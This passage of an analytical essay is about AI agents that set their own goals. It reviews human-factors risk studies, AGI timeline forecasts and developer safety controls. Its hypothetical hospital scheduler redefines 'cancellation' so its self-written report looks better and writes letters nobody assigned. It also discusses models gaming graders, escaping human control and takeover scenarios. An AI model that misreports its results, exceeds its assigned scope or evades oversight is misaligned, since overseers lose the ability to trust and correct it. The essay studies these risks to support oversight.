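Control can make up for some missing knowledge. If the manager knows that the agent sometimes starts unassigned work, that is reason enough to let it write only to patients with a booked operation, even if the manager doesn't predict referrals in particular. A cautious IT department might impose the same limit out of habit, and it would block the letters even if the manager knew nothing about the risk.

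Observation is also fairly easy to improve. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve several dangerous types of action without close review. This is only a correlation, but a hospital could try something similar. Its mail system could produce a weekly list of each new type of recipient the agent had written to, and "family doctors" would have appeared in the first week.

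When the agent redefines what counts as a cancellation, observation is the first part of oversight to fail. A manager may know that agents can change their own measures, and have full authority to halt this one, but still see a report in which failures keep falling. Restricting the agent's contacts would not help, because it has not written to anyone new. However, the theatre's own register would still show the real number of cancellations.

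## Human-factors studies of systems that do not exist yet

Nobody at the hospital restricted the scheduler's contacts, because nobody imagined that it would write to family doctors. Some human-factors researchers try to anticipate such problems before anyone builds the system. They describe the future system in detail, in what they call an "envisioned world", and work out how it could go wrong. A group around Paul Salmon and Scott McLean at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia has done several such studies of AGI.

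The group studies these systems before they exist because controls designed after a system is running may come too late. Road authorities, for instance, were slow to respond to the risks of mobile phones. Starting early means there are no users to watch and no accidents to investigate, so these studies produce lists of things that could happen.

### From a thought experiment to a map

In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) considered what fifteen categories of human-factors methods could add to the design of an AGI such as Prometheus, a hypothetical system described by the physicist Max Tegmark. They found some use for all fifteen, though some methods would need extending.

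The later studies specify their own systems because designers can't act on a general warning that an AGI might escape human control. A map of which messages have to reach which people is more useful. The group draws this map using Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, a framework other researchers have applied to air traffic control and submarine control rooms. It has separate networks for tasks, actors (people, organisations and machines) and the information they use. Analysts then combine the networks to show what information has to pass between linked tasks or actors.

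In the "broken links" technique, the analysts suppose one piece of information fails to cross one link, write down what could follow, and move on to the next. This can reveal accidents in which every component works, which a method that checks components one at a time could easily miss. At the hospital, the agent, the mail system and the monthly report all did what their designers intended, but the manager never heard about the referral letters.

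### MILTON, an imagined manager of roads

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) applied the technique to MILTON, a government-owned AGI that runs the roads of one Australian state around 2050. MILTON controls driverless cars, signs and surveillance systems, but some people still drive themselves. Its stated goals are safety, efficiency, a healthier environment and lower costs. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

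The researchers invented MILTON over three online workshops, and six of them then spent two days drawing the networks. The networks contained five main tasks, 33 actors and 41 pieces of information. One researcher broke the links, a second checked the results, and the others reviewed them.

One of the 41 pieces of information is MILTON's "objective functions", the goals that people have given it. These goals should pass from the task of managing the AGI, the only one of the five tasks that humans monitor, to the task in which MILTON runs its own operations. The analysts broke this link, so MILTON never received its goals. They concluded that it might then choose its own objective functions and might leave its operators' control to pursue them. They classified this as "removal from human control".

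A missing message is weak evidence that a machine would run out of control. A system without a target might also do nothing, as the agents on the simulated island tended to do after a few hours without a reset, or it might carry on with last year's target. Looking for bad outcomes is a proper part of risk assessment, but the map shows only that the message is missing, and the analysts predicted a runaway machine from their beliefs about AGI.

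The entry also traces self-set goals to a failure of communication, but the hospital's agent received its target correctly and changed it months later. That kind of change is hard to represent in the information network because, according to its connection scores, the objective functions feed into half of the other 40 pieces of information, while only two of those pieces feed into the objective functions. To study an agent that revises its goals, analysts would need to map what could influence those goals, such as the agent's notes, its users' praise or the contents of its own reports.

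The analysis of links from MILTON to its controllers applies better to systems that set their own goals. McLean and colleagues concluded that, without MILTON's plans, reasons or simulated scenarios, the controllers could not check whether its plans fit the rules and might lose control of it. This is true whoever chose the goal behind the plans. But a broken link in their analysis means that no message arrives, whereas the theatre manager received a report on time that used the wrong definition. The researchers do mention that MILTON might hide figures that reflect badly on it. A fuller analysis would test every link twice, once with no message and once with a misleading one.

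### The 363 risks

The broken links yielded 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between actors. One risk can belong to several types, so the counts by type add up to more than 363.

| Type of risk | Between tasks | Between actors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
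| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most of these are ordinary failures. For example, vehicle manufacturers can't use crash data to design safer cars if the data don't reach them. Public relations is a less obvious entry. MILTON depends on public acceptance, and if people hear too little about how it is performing, they may distrust it and have it removed.

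Self-preservation and removal from human control lie outside MILTON's stated goals. They account for few of the entries, but the number of entries doesn't measure how likely or serious a risk is, because it depends on how finely the analysts divided the map. If they had split "traffic status" into speed, density and delays, they would have listed more efficiency risks for the same roads.

McLean and colleagues call it a core finding that missing information would harm MILTON's ability to learn and improve itself or the roads, but this finding has a similar weakness. They coded 362 of the 363 risks as harming improvement of MILTON, the road system, or both. Every entry begins with missing information, so nearly every entry will involve something the system failed to learn.

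In the networks, MILTON would have no direct connection to pedestrians and cyclists, so it would have to influence them through apps and social media. The researchers suggest that it might also campaign against fallible human drivers, lobby governments or persuade insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. All of these actions could be subgoals of the assigned goal of safety, even if they look political. The researchers nevertheless expect MILTON to put "self-generated goals" first. This expectation is an assumption about AGI and does not follow from any link in the networks.

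### An uncrewed combat aircraft

The same eight researchers (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft system run by an AGI. In *When tomorrow comes*, they analysed it with broken links and a second technique, "broken nodes". The second technique starts from a work domain analysis, which connects a system's purposes at the top to its values, functions and finally physical equipment. Analysts suppose that one of these nodes fails and follow the connections to see what else is affected. In a hospital, "fair access to surgery" could be a node. If it failed, patients with complicated conditions might wait longer even though the theatres stayed full and the cancellation figures improved.

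The study sorts the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Existing defence design processes can handle most of the sub-optimal performance risks, but conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or superintelligence.

Two earlier papers on the aircraft ranked the dangers. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) used only the broken-nodes method, and *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) used three methods. Both concluded that the most critical risks come from an AGI that pursues its goals at the expense of other values, or that becomes too intelligent for people to manage, and that poor performance is less of a concern. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because the same people analysed the same imaginary aircraft.

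The reasoning behind the first of those risks is still sound. Safety engineers usually ask how a machine might fail to do its job. But an aircraft that destroys its assigned target and kills civilians nearby has done its job by one measure, and making it more capable could make the problem worse. In the simulated emergency room, agents that faithfully ranked patients by insurance had the same fault. Such problems can occur without a self-set goal, but when a system sets its own goal, analysts also can't list in advance the values it might damage, because they don't know what the goal will be.

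Over-control and enfeeblement can do harm even when the machine's goals are good. Over-control could mean that people restrict a system so tightly that it is useless, or that a system leaves people too little say in their own work. Enfeeblement is the loss of human ability through dependence. Bainbridge described its beginnings in operators who forgot how to run a plant by hand. It is worth listing separately because it builds up while everything is going well, so an organisation that only investigates failures will not see it. Reducing one of these risks can also increase the other. For example, a hospital that responds to enfeeblement by having staff redo much of the agent's work may end up with over-control.

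Salmon and colleagues call for controls on the developers of AGI, inside the AGI itself, and in the wider system around it. *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence*, UniSC's page for the group's three-year research project, gives common sense, morals and decision rules as examples of controls inside the AGI, and regulation, codes of practice and monitoring as examples of controls in the wider system. For an agent that can revise its own goals, controls outside the agent look more dependable, because it may also revise its decision rules.

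### Ten researchers answer three questions

In 2023 ten human-factors researchers, six of them from the MILTON team, published separate written answers to three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which human-factors concepts matter most for it, and how the discipline could help make it safe, ethical and usable. They wrote independently, with a guideline of 500 words each for all three answers, and allowed only minor corrections afterwards. Because they didn't have to agree on a common text, the published answers preserve their disagreements. But the ten were colleagues who had already chosen to work on AI safety, so their views can't represent those of the whole profession.

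They disagreed most about where the danger lies. Several thought it came from the machine's pursuit of goals. Salmon feared that an AGI could cause a catastrophe just by doing what its designers built it to do. McLean expected trouble from conflicts among assigned goals. A system balancing road safety, traffic flow and costs, for example, might drop some of them to make the mathematics manageable. Peter Hancock went furthest, predicting that AGI would try to manipulate whatever constraints people put on it.

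Others thought the danger came from people. Catherine Burns wrote, "Technology is not the risk; we are the risk", arguing that an AGI would learn from human behaviour, including its hatred and bias. Nancy Cooke did not accept that AGI is possible, but thought its risks would resemble those of guns or planes, which people can use well or badly. Missy Cummings worried more about people who already treated limited systems as if they were AGI, such as Tesla drivers who climbed into the back seat.

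The usual remedy is to align an AGI with human values, generally by expressing those values as quantities to maximise. Chris Baber doubted that people's values are clear or consistent enough for this, because people work out what they value by arguing over particular cases and their consequences. If Baber is right, a better definition of a cancellation would not permanently solve the hospital's problem, and the hospital would have to keep discussing what the figure is for.

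The paper's summary fairly reports a clear consensus that AGI could threaten human health and wellbeing, but it leaves out a disagreement about what to do first. Someone who shares Hancock's fear would first put limits on the machine, while someone who shares Cummings's would start with the people who trust it too much.

The proposals for control differ accordingly:

- McLean suggested minimum and maximum priorities for each goal, so that a system could not sacrifice one entirely to another.
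- Cooke wanted narrow systems that each do one thing well, with AI perhaps helping to coordinate them.
- Neville Stanton proposed introducing AGI in small steps, with contingency plans and a way to reverse each step.
- Salmon listed changes around the machine, including new laws, testing, training, supervision and emergency procedures.

Stanton's proposal suits self-set goals best, because reversing a step doesn't require anyone to have predicted the goal. With today's agents, though, reversing a step would require restoring the agent's notes as well as its software, since a changed goal can remain in the notes.

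Much of the rest advises the profession to work with AI developers, publish where they will read it, and train people in both fields. Hancock doubted that any of this would have much effect, because companies drop human-centred design when it threatens profits. Gemma Read argued that people may be unable to monitor a superintelligent system through any interface they design themselves, and that the AGI might end up designing the interface. The theatre manager already has a small version of this problem, because the agent writes the report that the manager uses to judge it.

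### From imagined AGI to agents in use

More recently, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to a case closer to real systems in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They analysed a generic AI company, pieced together from real developers' published documents, whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably restrict, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This can happen even if the agent's goals do not change.

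Carlucci and colleagues' first method was to look for gaps in the published plans. They found four important actions with no named person or team responsible, including pausing or restricting an AI system. They could identify someone in the documents who could widen a system's use before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it. They conclude only that outsiders can't tell whether anyone inside the companies has these responsibilities.

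The second method is to look for ways a control could fail even when someone uses it. For example, the order to stop an agent could arrive too late because approval takes time or the warning is waiting in a queue. The analysis flags a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. At the hospital's rate of 600 actions an hour, the agent would take 300 more actions before anyone saw the alert.

The third method looks for harm that builds up through ordinary work, with nothing broken. In one pattern, pressure to work faster loosens several safeguards at once. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes. Together they miss

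$$0.1^3 = 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. If each check slips to missing 30 per cent, the three together miss $0.3^3 = 0.027$, which is 27 times as many. If they also come to miss the *same* changes, the figure could reach 30 per cent. Yet each separate relaxation might have looked reasonable to the person who approved it.

In another pattern, the agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard for judging its later work. This could produce something like the redefined cancellation without the agent adopting a new goal. In a third pattern, reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code, then check whether the code does what the explanation claims instead of judging the code independently.

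A theoretical preprint, *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, also concerns AGI and treats alignment as a problem of control at several levels, from the machine up to the institutions that govern it. It proposes displays that show people the limits of safe operation, and it reinterprets well-known AI thought experiments as cases of "mode error", in which someone acts as though a machine were in a different mode. Mode error also describes what happened at the hospital in March, when the manager asked for fewer cancellations as though the agent were still using January's definition.

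### How much the method can establish

Every risk in these studies depends on what the analysts included in their models. They made public relations one of MILTON's five tasks and identified 73 risks to it. They left out MILTON's connection to the internet. Nobody outside the team validated the MILTON models; the stated reason was that no experts on such a system exist. The network of actors is supposed to include only links to and from MILTON, which with 33 actors allows at most 64, but the paper reports 546 and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Conclusions about the influence of social media are based partly on that network.

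Dependence on analysts is not unique to MILTON. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other people working from the same documents would plausibly find different hazards, but argue that the methods at least let readers inspect those judgements. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Two teams could measure the problem by mapping the same system separately and comparing their lists of hazards. If the lists barely overlapped, a third team would probably find still more hazards, and no one could rely on a single list being complete.

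None of the studies gives probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues decline even to rank their findings, because the necessary operating data aren't public and invented numbers would look more reliable than they are. Their refusal is honest, but a hospital with money for only three safeguards would get little help choosing them from a list of 363 unranked risks.

Some of the specifications are also out of date. The Australian group designed MILTON and the aircraft before agents like those of 2026 were in use. MILTON is a single government-owned system, and none of its 33 actors is an outside company that supplies and updates the underlying model. Carlucci and colleagues do consider a change of model, and point out that safeguards tuned to the old model may not suit the new one.

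The best argument for these methods is that testing a model alone can't reveal failures in the organisation that uses it. A benchmark score can't show that nobody has the authority to restrict an agent, or that the stop order needs three signatures. The methods are good at raising such possibilities, which people inside the organisation can then check against its records. The hospital could do this in an afternoon with a map of its own scheduler, asking of each link what would happen if the message were missing or wrong. It would catch the redefined cancellation only if somebody thought to include the definition of a cancellation on the map.

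## Forecasts of when such systems will appear, and why experts disagree

McLean and colleagues placed MILTON, their imagined road-management system, around 2050 to match published forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Those forecasts concern machines that can do a wide range of human work. Researchers have collected expert opinion on that since at least 2011, but they have rarely asked when AI systems will set their own goals, so a predicted date for AGI can't be treated as a date for such systems.

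### One expert, three dates

Suppose the hospital asks a computer scientist when AI systems will reach three milestones. The scientist predicts that a system will first be able to do almost any office job as well as a good professional in 2040. Some systems can already choose their own goals, the scientist says, since one agent was inventing its own cooking exercises in 2023 and others have picked projects when researchers left them without a task. But the scientist thinks hospitals may never let an agent choose its goals in real work, because no board would accept the liability.

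These answers don't conflict, because they concern three different things: general ability, one particular ability and an institution's decision. The answer about choosing goals also depends on how good the goals have to be. Many agents in 2026 will produce some goal if a person tells them to do whatever they want. If the hospital asked when an agent will regularly find projects that the doctors there are glad somebody started, the same scientist might name a year after 2040.

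AI systems can become able to act on their own before people permit it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's stock-market filing of 2 November, the company does not intend to let its model Claude design and build frontier models entirely on its own without effective human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. Permission can also come before ability, as when the staff of the AI Village let agents pick their own goals in 2025, while those agents were still making basic mistakes. Nobody gave permission for the hospital's referral letters, so a forecast of when boards will approve such agents would have missed them.

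### Forecasts in human-factors research

McLean and colleagues took their date range for the arrival of AGI, 2040 to 2070, from works published in 2011 and 2016, although they call AGI "imminent" in their abstract.

The ten human-factors researchers who published separate answers about AGI in 2023 disagreed more widely. Nancy Cooke did not accept that AGI is possible. She thought people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that a machine could not replicate a human, just as a human could not replicate a dog's sense of smell. Neville Stanton cited predictions ranging from 50–100 years to never. Scott McLean was sceptical until chatbots such as ChatGPT appeared, and then thought AGI was possible but still a long way off. Peter Hancock expected AGI to produce independent behaviour "imminently", and his was the only one of these four forecasts to describe something close to AI setting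 its own goals.

Stanton is also a co-author of the MILTON study, and both papers cite the same 2011 article. Fifty to 100 years from 2011 is 2061 to 2111, which overlaps only the last decade of the MILTON range. Readers who see the two ranges separately could easily mistake them for independent forecasts.

Cooke's objection, whatever its merits against AGI, has little bearing on self-set goals, because an agent doesn't have to replicate a person to choose a goal. The agent in the text kitchen chose goals without coming close to replicating a person.

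### Surveys, panels and markets

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, covering 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

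The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer source, regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of the poll held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year in which that would happen.

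Forecasting sites provide a third kind of evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a combined estimate from the sites Metaculus and Manifold.

| Who answered | When | What had to happen | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
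| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines could be built to do so for any occupation | 2116 |
| Users of forecasting sites | By December 2025 | AGI, as each site's questions define it | 2030 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

None of these groups answered a question about who chooses the machine's goals. The word "unaided" in the 2023 wording comes closest, but a machine can do a task without help and still be following someone's instructions. "Could be built" also leaves open whether anyone would build the machine or let it work.

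The panel's 2050 is easy to misread because it applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thinks 80 per cent likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

The overall chance is 50 per cent when the conditional chance is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. The experts put the conditional chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent around 2057. This estimate is rough because it comes from multiplying medians from separate questions.

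These dates change quickly. In 2022, researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence for 2060 and full automation for 2164. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts were 2047 and 2116, which are 13 and 48 years earlier. A single year of research could not justify a 48-year change if the earlier forecast had rested on a careful model, which suggests that many of the answers were closer to impressions.

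The 2026 panel also made a more testable forecast. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and measures how long a task a model can complete. When the poll opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the poll still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, a level the experts had expected models to take most of a year to reach. This error is only a weak reason to suspect that their forecast of 2050 is also too late, because software tasks are only part of their definition.

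### How fast AI research is moving

Many of the shortest forecasts depend on AI speeding up the development of better AI. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

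METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on an internal index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4.

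METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Most of the work that sped up served aims that Anthropic's researchers had chosen.

Readers can't check the main conclusion because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them. That makes its judgement more credible than the company's own, but it is still based on figures the public has not seen.

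Anthropic has since said that it crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part. In an August report, the company had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it more likely that they had not.

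On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast. As Zinner points out, Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Heavy use of AI may not speed up progress everywhere. A second laboratory could find that AI writes most of its code but that its models are improving no faster than before.

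AI might still be contributing a great deal at the laboratory if ideas were also getting harder to find. And if the laboratory measured progress with its own index, nobody could tell how much of the contrast with Anthropic was real. An evaluator with the same access to both could settle that by applying one index to both laboratories' internal models.

### A forecast of takeover

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems might take over, which is different from setting their own goals. A takeover requires AI systems to gain power that people can't take back. Agents could set their own goals in thousands of offices without gaining such power, and a takeover could come from systems that never set a goal in the sense used here. One route to a takeover could be training that rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so that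 they learn to game the grading.

Such warnings are also hard to check for accuracy. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of a takeover within three years, the most likely outcome is still no takeover, so three years without one would count only mildly against the forecaster. The theatre manager would also learn nothing from those three years about whether the scheduler will start a new project on its own.

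### How much of the disagreement is about words

In the 2023 survey, researchers from the same population put full automation of occupations 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation should come no later than that point, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do any occupation. The AI Futures Project adds that answers also varied greatly depending on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a certain year or the year for a certain probability.

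When experts and superforecasters answered an identical question in 2026, their forecasts were only three years apart, so much of the gap between published dates comes from differences in wording. Wording doesn't explain all of it, because the middle range of the experts' forecasts still ran from 2039 to 2065 even though they were all given the same definition.

Definitions matter even more in forecasts about self-set goals, because a loose definition has already been met and a strict one may never be. A usable question would have to name something an outsider could check, such as the year by which at least a hundred organisations will report an agent that spent a month or more on a project that no person had assigned or approved. A survey could put this question to the same people who forecast AGI. If those who expect AGI in the 2030s also gave early dates here, and the sceptics gave late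 ones, the disagreement would really be about general ability. If the two sets of dates were unrelated, AGI forecasts would be of almost no use to a supervisor.

### Extending a trend

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's task-length measurements, shows how much depends on which stretch of a curve a forecaster extends. Before 2024, the length of task that AI models could complete grew about threefold a year, which is close to METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months. Later it grew about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from Mythos's 3.1 hours in May 2026 and assuming that either pace holds gives these dates:

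| Length of task at 80% success | Doubling every 7 months | Growing tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Early 2027 | October 2026 |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | Late 2031 | Early 2029 |

The experts on the 2026 panel put the eight-hour mark at 2030, so they were not extending either line. They may have expected a slowdown. The analysis also forecasts one, in 2026 or 2027, once the training method behind the recent gains takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but it still suggests a median of three years to AGI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow, which makes the curve harder to follow.

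Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, draws the most dramatic conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms. If both used to contribute equally and compute grows as before, then doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour $L$ and experimental compute $C$ matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

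$$\sqrt{L \times C},$$

so tripling it without more compute requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for other assumptions and puts the initial figure at four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, she thinks the boost needed today may be about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report. If it keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

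That chain of reasoning amplifies any error at its start. With equal contributions, an overall acceleration of $r$ requires algorithms to improve $2r-1$ times as fast and labour to grow by a factor of $(2r-1)^2$. METR's lowest figure, 1.1, then gives a labour boost of only 1.4 times, which amounts to researchers having a useful assistant, while its highest, 2.9, gives a boost of 23 times, which would transform their profession.

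The square root is a second weak point, because it assumes that more of one input can partly replace another. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, considers what happens if it can't. Suppose that half of a researcher's time used to go on writing code and that nothing else gets faster. If AI makes the coding $s$ times as fast, output grows by at most

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/s},$$

which is 1.8 when $s$ is 10 and never reaches 2. Research probably lies somewhere between a square root and a strict bottleneck, since AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, though, so outsiders can't weigh that finding properly.

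The evidence has already changed some people's minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and has automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. Those who expect slow progress should reconsider if Anthropic's pace stays doubled through 2027 on new tests where models do not already score near the maximum. If the pace falls back while the company uses more AI than ever, those who expect an explosion should reconsider, because something other than research labour would have been limiting progress.

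Even if Todd is right, a system could lead research without deciding what the research is for. It could run every experiment in a laboratory to meet a target that the laboratory's managers set.

### Whether choosing worthwhile goals is a separate skill

Some people expect AI systems' judgement about goals to improve along with their other abilities. Others think a model can become excellent at assigned work and remain poor at deciding what is worth doing.

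*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* offers some support for a gap between the two, finding that AI agents for scientific discovery don't yet formulate their own problems. A comment on Kwa's analysis describes something similar in business. Cheaper coding lets a company test more product ideas, but the company finds good ones about as often as before.

Neither is strong evidence. Perhaps the discovery agents don't pose problems because nobody built them to, and the comment reports one person's experience. There is also some evidence on the other side. The agents on the simulated island discovered a way of throwing that the researchers hadn't known was possible, and agents in the AI Village started a history of the village that others chose to join. Choosing goals well also draws on abilities that assigned work develops, such as predicting consequences and working out what other people want. It would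 be surprising if those abilities improved and the choice of goals didn't improve at all.

A fair test of whether choosing research projects is a separate skill from carrying them out would have experienced researchers and AI agents each propose fifty projects in the same field. A third group would carry out a random selection without knowing who had proposed each one, and judges would rate the value of the results a year later. The case for a separate skill would be weak if the agents' projects did as well as the researchers', and strong if two further generations of models got much better at assigned research but still proposed mediocre projects.

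This disagreement matters less to a supervisor than it seems to. Poor judgement delays the arrival of agents that choose worthwhile projects, but it doesn't stop an agent from starting bad ones. The hospital's scheduler, for example, didn't need much insight into regional medicine to write to the family doctors.

### Whether anyone wants to buy it

A hospital that buys an AI agent to reduce cancelled operations would see it as defective if it spent a day on something else. If most customers think this way, agents that choose their own goals could remain rare for decades after they become possible, and forecasts based on technical trends will be far too early. Such agents would arrive even later if governments acted on calls not to build them at all.

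AI companies have their own reasons to want more independent systems. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is strong evidence of demand for automated research, but weaker evidence of demand for systems that set their own goals, because the company also says it wants people to stay in control of how frontier models develop. The filing is a prospectus, so it is also partly a sales document.

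Demand for AI systems that set their own goals could grow even if no customer asks for one. Writing precise instructions takes effort, and a hospital manager whose agent has done well for a year may gradually replace "reduce cancellations by a tenth" with "keep the theatres running well" and then with "improve care". Each instruction leaves more for the agent to decide, and by the last one it is choosing its own projects, even though the hospital never decided to buy an agent that does this.

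Sales records would be better evidence than opinions about whether organisations want AI systems that set their own goals. Suppose a vendor offered an agent with an optional setting that lets it start projects without approval. If organisations paid extra for the setting and kept it on after the trial, those who doubt the demand would have to reconsider. If most turned it off within a month, forecasters who assume that capable systems will automatically be allowed to set their own goals should predict dates years later.

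### Whether goals can arrive without anyone's intention

Doubts about demand matter little if training can give a system goals that nobody wanted. The date when such systems appear would then depend on training methods, and a company might pass it without noticing. The worry about models that game their grading is part of this argument, as is the experiment in which Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more and more with its grader as training went on.

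However, that tendency came from training and doesn't show that a model will take up new goals during operation. The agents on the island tended to stop when nobody prompted them and needed an automatic message to keep going, which is evidence against the idea that ambitious projects will readily emerge on their own. A forecaster who expects unintended goals soon has to explain this behavior. The explanation may be that companies trained those models for conversations in which a person always speaks next, and that models trained for weeks of independent work will behave differently.

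Researchers can test this as longer training becomes normal. They could leave each new model running with ordinary tools and no message telling it to continue, then record how often it starts a project and whether it returns to that project after a reset. If models keep stopping even as their training on long tasks increases, people who expect goals to emerge unintentionally should move their forecasts later. If newer models increasingly continue on their own, or if audits of ordinary deployments at several companies find long-running projects that no instruction explains, sceptics should move their forecasts earlier, even if no system yet meets any survey's definition of AGI.

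## Rules, company practice and the incidents that tested them

A hospital whose agent is already writing letters can't wait for forecasters to agree before deciding which powers people will keep. People can keep the choice of goals, the right to approve a change of goal, the right to be asked, or the power to stop the agent. They can also divide these powers among the agent's builder, the hospital and the manager. Companies and legislators have worked on most of these arrangements, but nearly always for agents whose goals are assigned to them.

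### Limits on which goals the agent may adopt

The hospital could list the goals it permits, such as fewer cancellations and shorter gaps between operations, and rule out everything else. Or it could list what it forbids, such as spending money or changing clinical priorities, and allow the rest. A permitted list rules out goals that nobody has imagined, including any good ones. A forbidden list allows those good ideas but stops only the bad ones that somebody foresaw. Referrals would probably have been on neither list, so only the permitted list would have ruled them out.

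The agent still has to interpret a list in its instructions. AI developers have turned to limits on what the agent can reach, which are easier to enforce. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI announced in October that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training, after a series of incidents. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

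Such a limit on access works whatever the agent is trying to do, as does a rule that lets the scheduler write only to booked patients. But any useful agent needs access to something, and access to the timetable and the monthly report was enough for the scheduler to redefine a cancellation.

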